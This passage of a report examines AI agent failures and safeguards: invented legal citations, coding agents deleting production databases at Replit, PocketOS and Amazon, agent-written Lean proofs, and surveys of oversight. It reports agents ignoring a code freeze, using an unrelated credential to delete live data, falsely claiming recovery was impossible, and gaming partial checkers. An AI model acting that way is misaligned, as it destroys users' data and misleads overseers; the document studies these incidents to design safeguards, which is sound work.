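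|---|---|
| Two training modules that lawyers must complete before they get access to AI tools | The firm tracks completion |
| A written rule to verify every AI answer and citation independently | Lawyers did not follow it |
| The firm's general review of legal citations | Reviewers missed the AI errors and others that appear to be human |

The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Legal Cheek reports that Boies Schiller told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed everything it had filed in the case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* counts roughly 40 corrections, including wrong page numbers and quotations that aren't in the cited cases. Some were minor errors in other documents that Sullivan & Cromwell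 does not attribute to AI.

The training warned lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm didn't let lawyers use the AI tools until they had completed the training, but a lawyer could still file a motion without doing the verification. The general review was the only remaining safeguard inside the firm, and the letter doesn't explain why it failed. Reviewers may have assumed that someone had already checked the citations.

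The firm could have closed this gap by refusing to file a motion until someone had recorded, for each citation, that they had opened the case and found the cited passage. Someone could still falsify the record, but if they forgot to complete it, the motion would not be filed.

The case went ahead despite the errors. Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) reports that on April 22 the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States. But the firm can't rely on an opponent to find its mistakes, particularly because an emergency motion may ask the judge to act before hearing the other side, as part of this one did.

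Other large firms have had similar problems. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator in May. Richards, Layton & Finger apologised to a Delaware court for AI errors, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

### Rules and sanctions

Some courts now require lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library describes a Florida rule under which filings must verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". California's bar has proposed a similar duty, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. Florida's wording is better than a rule that covers only whether a case exists, which would miss real cases that are misdescribed. But the rule works only if the person who signs has read the cases. Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged in its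 letter that a local court rule already made the firm responsible for the accuracy of its filings. No study seems to have examined whether such rules reduce errors.

Sanctions punish either kind of error, but only after someone has found it. They vary widely:

- The lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay $5,000.
- A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
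- A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Liu and colleagues note that courts have increased penalties because milder ones did not stop the problem. The rising number of cases shows that sanctions haven't been enough, though there might have been even more cases without them. Paying the opponents who find errors helps by covering the cost of checking. Sanctions probably work least well on people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case and often can't afford a legal database.

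### Automated citation checking

Software can catch errors before anyone files the document. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,300 short legal passages, mostly from briefs written before 2022. They planted errors in half of the brief excerpts and added 300 AI-written summaries of cases, most of them wrong. Agents then searched legal databases and the web for the errors in 390 of the passages. The false alarms in this table follow from the published detection and precision rates:

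| Agent | Errors found, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | about 120 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | about 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | about 330 |

GPT-5 is the better choice if someone has time to look into every warning. Claude Code wastes less of that person's time but misses more than a third of the errors. In real filings, where errors are presumably rarer than in the test, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

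All but the weakest of the five models in the main comparison found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched case names. GPT-5 also found 83% of misdescribed cases and 95% of altered quotations, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often omit page numbers. The misdescribed cases in the test may be easier to spot than those in real filings, because the researchers created many of them by changing the meaning of a correct sentence.

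Many false alarms came from gaps in the data. The test passages contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 66% of them as invented, and GPT-5 labeled 25%. A checker for court use should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist" and leave a person to determine whether a citation that was not found is real.

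Software with fixed rules can fully check a formal mathematical proof, but only part of a legal argument. A lookup can establish that a case exists and that its name matches the citation, but whether the case supports the argument is a matter of interpretation. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the answer also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A sensible approach would be to run the lookup on every citation and have a lawyer read each case that matters to the argument.

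Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 30% of the short passages, which had at most 17 citations each. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

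## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Deleted customer records can be harder to fix than an invented legal citation, which a law firm can correct by filing a new version, because the company may have nothing to restore them from. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user told it not to change anything. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small software company, and the backups seemed to be gone too. Both customers eventually got their data back. Both agents made serious mistakes, but they could do so much damage only because they had access that let them delete live data.

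### Environments, credentials and backups

Software companies usually run several copies of a system, called environments. Production is the copy that customers use, with their real data. Development and staging are copies for building and testing, where a mistake should do no harm. This works only if actions in a test copy can't affect production.

A program gets permission to act on a system by presenting a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a key). The system checks what the token allows, but not why someone is using it. A company can therefore keep a token with far more permissions than it needs for years without noticing.

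When a program deletes data through an API, the interface through which programs send commands to a service, the data may disappear immediately, with no recycle bin to recover it from as there usually is on a laptop. Some services use a soft delete, which hides the data and erases it only after a set period. Without a soft delete, recovery depends on backups. A backup from last night limits the loss to a day's work, but a backup stored with the original data can be deleted along with it.

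### Replit, July 2025

On Replit, people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

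The agent queried the database, got empty results and ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged what the agent told him if he had known what he has since learned about such tools.

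SaaStr's own account mostly blames the setup. Replit used one database for both building and running the app, but Lemkin had assumed there were two. He also had no way to enforce a code freeze. When he tried again two days later, the agent broke the new freeze within seconds.

Some details are uncertain. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and The Stack doubts that a quickly built test project counts as production. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can give a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not it is true. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

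Masad announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read the production database but not change it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags any change to the database's structure that could remove data and waits for approval. Users who remove a production database have seven days to ask Replit to restore it.

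Users can still weaken this protection. It covers production databases that Replit manages, but not those that users connect from elsewhere. In a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called separate databases "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the arrangement that exposed Lemkin's data.

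### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. On Friday, April 24, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

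The agent looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

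Railway did later recover all of it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the company's account, which differs from Crane's on several points:

| | Crane, about a day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the easiest route produced the broadest one |
| Deletion | Nothing stood between the request and the loss | The API deleted at once, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
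| Backups | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site |

Crane wrote before the recovery, so he could not have known that copies survived. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

Railway already knew that its API lacked the dashboard's protection. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had written in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API and lost a company's production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. If Railway keeps off-site copies for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, one may have existed here too, but the employee didn't mention it.

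A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API would also be delayed by 48 hours. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but nobody required it here.

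Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are mostly compatible, because the agent may have chosen a drastic repair and the access settings may have allowed it. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which addresses the gap its employees described. Amazon and its employees disagree more sharply about an earlier outage, which the employees linked to another of the company's AI tools and which Amazon says never affected AWS. Amazon's review of the December incident is internal, so outsiders know less about it than about the deletions at Replit and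 PocketOS.

### Instructions and permission limits

A code freeze written in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but no software compares the action with the instruction unless someone has built a separate check. With a permission limit, the database or API rejects the action whatever the model produces.

Suppose an agent obeys a freeze 99.9% of the times it could break it. If 1,000 such occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the freeze at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a better model that obeys 99.99% of the time, the chance is still about 10%. An agent with read-only access can't change the data through that access, however often it tries.

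Written rules also need interpretation. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which the rule's wording didn't cover. Most people would understand that the reason for the rule covers both, but a company can't rely on a model always applying the rule that way.

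Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and the three incidents support this. They also show that companies set permission limits badly, since the limits on the token at PocketOS and on the engineer's permissions at Amazon were too wide. A company could discover overly wide limits in advance by using the agent's credentials to attempt a forbidden action on a disposable copy of the system.

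The agents still made bad choices. The one at PocketOS used a token meant for something else and deleted a volume without checking what was in it. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about recovery when he needed to know his options. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but they still make them. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

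### Which safeguards would have worked

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Would have prevented it | In place, but the token reached production | Unclear |
| Narrow credentials | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the token couldn't delete volumes | Would have prevented it, on Amazon's account |
| Delayed deletion | Probably no help, since the agent wiped records inside the database | Would have made it quick to undo | Unclear |
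| Independent backups | Could have restored the data, as the rollback did | Could have restored the data much sooner | Little help, since nobody reported lost data |
| Approval gate | Would have prevented it if software enforced the gate | Would have prevented it if the reviewer saw that the data was live | Would probably have prevented it |

Separate environments protect production only if they are actually isolated from each other. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was told to modify only a test copy of a project but deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. It had misread where the test copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, which makes one folder lead to another.

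Narrow credentials would have helped in all three incidents, but a credential can be restricted by environment or by action. Railway's project tokens can restrict a program to one environment. PocketOS needed a token to manage web addresses that probably belonged to its production service, so a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

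Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's newer service, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. He adds that an agent can't "go rogue" there because it has only a fixed set of tools. That claim seems too strong, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

Delayed deletion adds very little work because nobody has to approve anything in advance. It works if someone notices the mistake in time, as PocketOS's customers would have done by the next morning. But if a company opens an archive only once a year, it might not notice the loss until long after the 48 hours had passed. The agent must also be unable to skip the delay. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asks Railway to erase a leftover volume immediately and receives an automated reply that not even staff can shorten the wait.

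A soft delete for whole volumes doesn't help if an agent empties a table without deleting the volume. Backups cover that case and many unforeseen mistakes, provided the agent can't access them with its credentials. Cross also reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access. However, restoring a backup takes time, and a company that has never practised it may, like Lemkin, have only the agent to ask whether it will work.

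An approval step must be one the agent can't complete itself. Crane suggests methods such as confirmation by text message or email. Requiring someone to type "DELETE" in a box would not stop an agent that can type, and an agent with access to the company's email could also approve its own request by email. The reviewer also needs to know what the action would affect. Someone asked to approve the deletion of a volume identified only by a long code might well agree, particularly after approving many harmless requests, but would probably stop if told that "this volume contains all current reservations".

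### Ordinary failures or a new kind of risk?

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the Kiro outage. The earlier deletion at Railway supports this view, because a customer trying to repair a fault made much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent. The remedies, separating test systems from live ones and restricting credentials, also long predate language models.

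However, agents use their access differently from the programs these systems were built for. A script that updates web addresses runs the same commands every time, so it will never delete a volume, even if its token allows it. An agent with the same token may use any permission the token grants if that looks like a way to finish the task. A permission that was harmless for years can therefore become dangerous once an agent finds it, even if no settings have changed.

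Abdelwahab also says that agents work faster than people, may not grasp that production matters more than staging, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab adds that many of the people using agents now are not engineers. An experienced developer would probably have checked whether Replit kept test data and live data apart.

The ordinary view is more useful for choosing safeguards, because well-known controls would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS deletions and, according to Amazon, the Kiro outage. But access settings that have been safe enough for staff and scripts may not be safe for agents. Amazon's engineers seem to have assumed they were when they let an agent use their own permissions.

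None of these incidents shows how often agents destroy data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Like the list of court cases about invented citations, this count gives no failure rate without a total to compare it with. Publicity also distorts such counts. Crane's post about an agent spread widely within a day, while a customer who had deleted a production volume by hand got one reply.

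Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report includes no figures. To test this, a company would have to compare the rate of harmful changes made by agents with the rate for engineers doing similar work with the same access.

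## Mathematics verified by a proof checker

Agents have deleted production databases with a single wrong command. Agents that write formal mathematics, however, can make thousands of mistakes without spoiling the result, because a program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects any proof with an error. In 2026, teams of agents used a checker called Lean to complete proofs of two famous theorems within weeks.

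### How a proof checker works

An author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof in a formal language, which resembles a programming language. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The author first defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof then goes like this:

1. Take any two even numbers, a and b.
2. By the definition, a = m + m and b = n + n for some whole numbers m and n.
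3. So a + b = (m + m) + (n + n).
4. Rearranging gives (m + n) + (m + n).
5. This is a whole number added to itself, so a + b is even.

If an agent wrote (m × n) + (m × n) in step 4, Lean would reject the proof, however persuasive the agent's explanation, because the expression doesn't follow from step 3 by any rule of arithmetic. An agent trying to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd would fail however often it tried, because the statement is false.

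Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a small program, the kernel, has to accept each finished proof. A mistake in the rest of Lean, which helps people and agents write proofs, therefore can't make a wrong proof valid. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

Every proof rests on axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but authors can add others. They can also mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later, so anyone who relies on a proof needs to check for added axioms and unfilled gaps.

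### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a year's work to repair a serious gap that a reviewer had found in his earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic rewrote the proof in Lean, a proof checker that requires every step a published proof skips. The agents took 11 days, whereas mathematicians had expected to need years.

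Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that divides work into cards. Each card holds one statement and, eventually, its proof. An agent could split a difficult statement into smaller ones and prove the original from them, leaving the smaller ones for other agents to prove. The platform recorded how the cards depended on each other and which were ready to work on.

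This gave the agents a shared record outside their limited context windows, much as an ordering system could have kept a record of what the café's agent had already bought. Anthropic credits the platform with the success, but it didn't run a controlled comparison, and the final proof included some work from the failed attempts.

People did little of the mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the effort, occasionally told the agents what to do first. People wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the final theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run.

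The agents made many mistakes. Some of the smaller statements they wrote were false, and trying to prove them would have wasted time, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had approved a false statement. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

The agents also misjudged how long their work would take. One step that they expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. Another agent expected a different step to take days, but that step depended on a result that the project had estimated would take months. Such errors can disrupt a schedule without making the proof wrong.

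The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so it had not established whether the cards fitted together. For example, two statements that relied on each other could both pass. About 25 minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

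The team then recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. One tool confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that its final statement matched a reference written in advance. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the setup. One agent led the other 999, and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directed them. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, in a sandbox without internet access, and a grader checked every proof submitted to the shared version, so a failed attempt could stay in one agent's copy without affecting the others.

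This team finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one seventh as long. The speeds of the two runs are not comparable, because Anthropic gave the agents a head start of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project. The second run still suggests that agents can coordinate without a specialised platform if they have some kind of shared record.

### The classification of finite simple groups

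The second theorem is about symmetry. A cube can be turned in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, and these 24 rotations form a group. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. It contains 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

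Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom Math produced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial plan of the proof, and their paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors. So people seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat project, where one researcher gave occasional instructions.

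The work uncovered errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. The team had to make 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious error was in the proof of a key result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true, and that Axiom's team proved it in a different way.

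A human reader who believes a result may overlook a faulty step in its proof. Lean rejects the step even if the result is true, so whoever is translating the proof has to find another way to prove the result. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions an error in the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Why unreliable agents can produce a reliable proof

If agents get each theorem right 99.9% of the time and nobody checks their work, the chance that all 29,511 theorems are right is 0.999^29511, or about one in seven trillion. If instead only one attempt in ten succeeds but a checker rejects every failure, the agents need ten attempts per theorem on average, or about 295,000 in all, and every theorem they finish is right.

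With a proof checker, a lower success rate makes the work slower and more expensive but doesn't let more errors through. An agent's consistency hardly matters as long as it can solve a problem at least once, which pass@k measures.

Retrying doesn't help if the agents can't solve a problem at all or if the statement is false, but the project then stops at a gap that everyone can see. The bank employee in Thinkingbox had no such warning, because his agent told him it had updated his access when it hadn't.

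Failed attempts also have to be harmless. A rejected proof changes nothing outside the project, but the proof checker doesn't protect the computer it runs on. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes checking Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a larger one.

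### When the statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but doesn't require a, b and c in a^n + b^n = c^n to be positive. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false.

This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement true but trivial is more dangerous. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how two lines of code can make Lean accept "1 + 0 = 0". The first line redefines the plus sign as multiplication, and the second correctly proves that 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's standard checking tools did not flag this. Comparing the statement with a reference that uses the normal definitions, as Anthropic did for Fermat, should catch it.

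For the classification, checking the statement is much harder. Its meaning depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and as of mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. People also have far less to read than before, because the 5,600 lines are only about 0.013% of the whole.

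A reader can also misunderstand what a checked proof covers. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The written proof can also differ from the checked one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written argument. A correct Lean proof still establishes the statement written in Lean, but a mathematician reading the written version can't assume that Lean has checked its argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity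 in mathematical writing, though this doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### Hidden assumptions and faults in the checker

An agent can make a theorem easier to prove by adding an assumption. An extra axiom is fairly easy to find, because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Contradictory conditions in the theorem itself are harder to spot. If a theorem begins with "let n be a number below 3 and above 5", any conclusion about n is technically true, because no such number exists. Rute (2025) warned in a later discussion that AI-written proofs can contain such contradictions, but said they had been rare so far.

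The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted only because of a kernel bug. Three days after the false proof was published in July, another programmer reduced it to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

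This is a good reason to use a second kernel, since two programs written independently are less likely to share a bug. In Anthropic's office shop, by contrast, the AI manager ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and missed the same bad deals.

### A correct proof that few people can use

The Fermat proof is correct but very hard to read. In an assessment included in Anthropic's record, Claude found that the published code has no comments and that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file. Claude concluded that the proof would fail most of Mathlib's automatic entry rules. When the team updated Lean and Mathlib to newer versions, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

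Some names in the code are also misleading, because the agents proved several major theorems only in the special cases they needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who finds "Ribet's theorem" in the code could wrongly assume that the agents proved the general version. The project's documentation warns against this.

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, uses the term "semantic debt" for this kind of problem, in which people build on definitions and results whose meaning nobody has checked. Guu encountered it while connecting the classification to another large library. The code may still compile when its users no longer know which mathematical claims it supports. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

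A mathematician who wants to use the proof's methods on another problem needs to understand the code, but someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true doesn't. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

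### Partial checkers in other work

Most professional work has only partial checkers, which catch some kinds of error and miss others:

| Checker | What it can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms | The statement means something else |
| Software tests | The program works in the tested cases | It fails in other cases |
| Accounting reconciliation | Two sets of records agree | Both contain the same mistake |
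| Thinkingbox's hidden checks | The databases match the correct result | The agent misinforms the customer |
| Citation lookup | The cited case exists | The case doesn't support the argument |

Software tests can still support a large project. TeamDay's *Anthropic* describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler for the C language, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could compile the core of the Linux operating system, called the kernel. The computing cost $20,000. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, stressed the quality of the tests because agents work towards whatever passes them.

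He also had an unusually good standard of comparison in GCC, an established compiler. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* explains that the agents compiled some parts of Linux with their own compiler and the rest with GCC to find out which parts caused a failure. A company that wants new software for its own claims procedure usually has no finished program to compare it with.

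Retrying is riskier with a partial checker because each attempt is another chance for a mistake to get through. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the checker passes a wrong one. If the checker passes every correct attempt and the agent retries until something passes, then:

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

When a checker misses 5% of errors (f = 0.05), about 5% of the accepted work is wrong if the agent is right half the time, and about 31% is wrong if the agent is right one time in ten. A complete checker misses no errors, so none of the accepted work is wrong, however weak the agent is. The formula assumes that f stays the same from one attempt to the next. If an agent learns what the tests miss, f rises and more of the accepted work is wrong. In APEX-Agents, hedged answers that gave two valuations instead of one passed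 the original grader, but a banker who needed a single figure could not have used them.

Accounting reconciliation has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent refunds $54 to the wrong customer and records the payment accurately. The shop's ledger matches the bank statement, so reconciliation doesn't detect the mistake. If the agent records $45, reconciliation will reveal the difference, but only after the money has left the account. The shop then has to recover the payment, whereas a mathematician can discard a failed proof.

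## How companies constrain agents, and tests of workflow design

Few companies have anything like a proof checker for their own work. Companies that use agents mostly limit what the agents can do and have people check the results. Surveys show how common these limits are, and a few experiments that change only the software around the model give some idea of which limits help.

### Agents that companies already use

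Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that were already serving real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about a system in production or in a pilot. All the survey questions were optional, so the percentages rest on very different numbers of answers:

| Finding | Share | Based on |
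|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses an existing model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviews |
| The team sets the sequence of steps in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 interviews |

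The 74% figure for human evaluation has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. It shows that most teams use human checks, but it doesn't establish Pan and colleagues' claim that these teams depend primarily on them, because teams could tick several methods and 52% also ticked checking by another model.

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, in that order, but it chooses how to do each step. A second model then scores how confident it is in each answer. Experts handle the low-confidence cases and check a random sample of the others.

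The random sample matters because the second model can be confident and wrong. Without the sample, the team would learn of a mistake only when someone lost money or a patient's approval was late. But the sample protects few patients. If 2% of the confident answers were wrong and experts checked one in twenty, they would catch, on average, one of the 20 errors in every thousand confident answers.

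Another team's agent helps engineers find out why a live service has failed. It can read information about the production system but can't change anything, and it reaches that system only through a layer of tools the team built. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. The agent could misdiagnose a fault, and a tired engineer might follow its advice, but it couldn't delete a database by itself, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did.

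Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moves old software to a newer version. The team could allow more freedom because it had better checks. The agent works in a sandbox, and its changes have to pass automated tests before they reach production.

The study can't show that these limits made the agents successful. The researchers recruited teams through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, and interviewed only teams whose agents had reached users. Failed projects may have used the same limits. Prototypes in the survey ran for more steps than deployed agents. Teams may tighten the limits before release, or tightly limited agents may be more likely to be released.

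The findings are also old for this field, so the ten-step figure may well be out of date. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

### Are companies loosening the limits?

Later surveys don't show a steady move towards unsupervised agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders, sponsored by two technology vendors, only 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own (Fortune, 2025). *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers in which agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

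*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), from the technology news site VentureBeat, reports on respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% said they let agents make certain production changes after automated tests alone, or were working towards this within a year, down from 75% in July.

The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk cases, with the 24% who were preparing to, so it overstates how common the practice is. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

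August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points. If July's group was a similar size, a fall of 19 points is larger than chance would normally produce. But the surveys used separate groups of people who chose to take part, so a change in who answered could also explain the fall.

One known change in the respondents can't explain why fewer were willing to drop human review in August than in July. The share with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53%. In July, this group was more willing than the others to drop review, so its growth should have raised August's figure. Within the group, the share willing to drop review fell from 88% to 61%.

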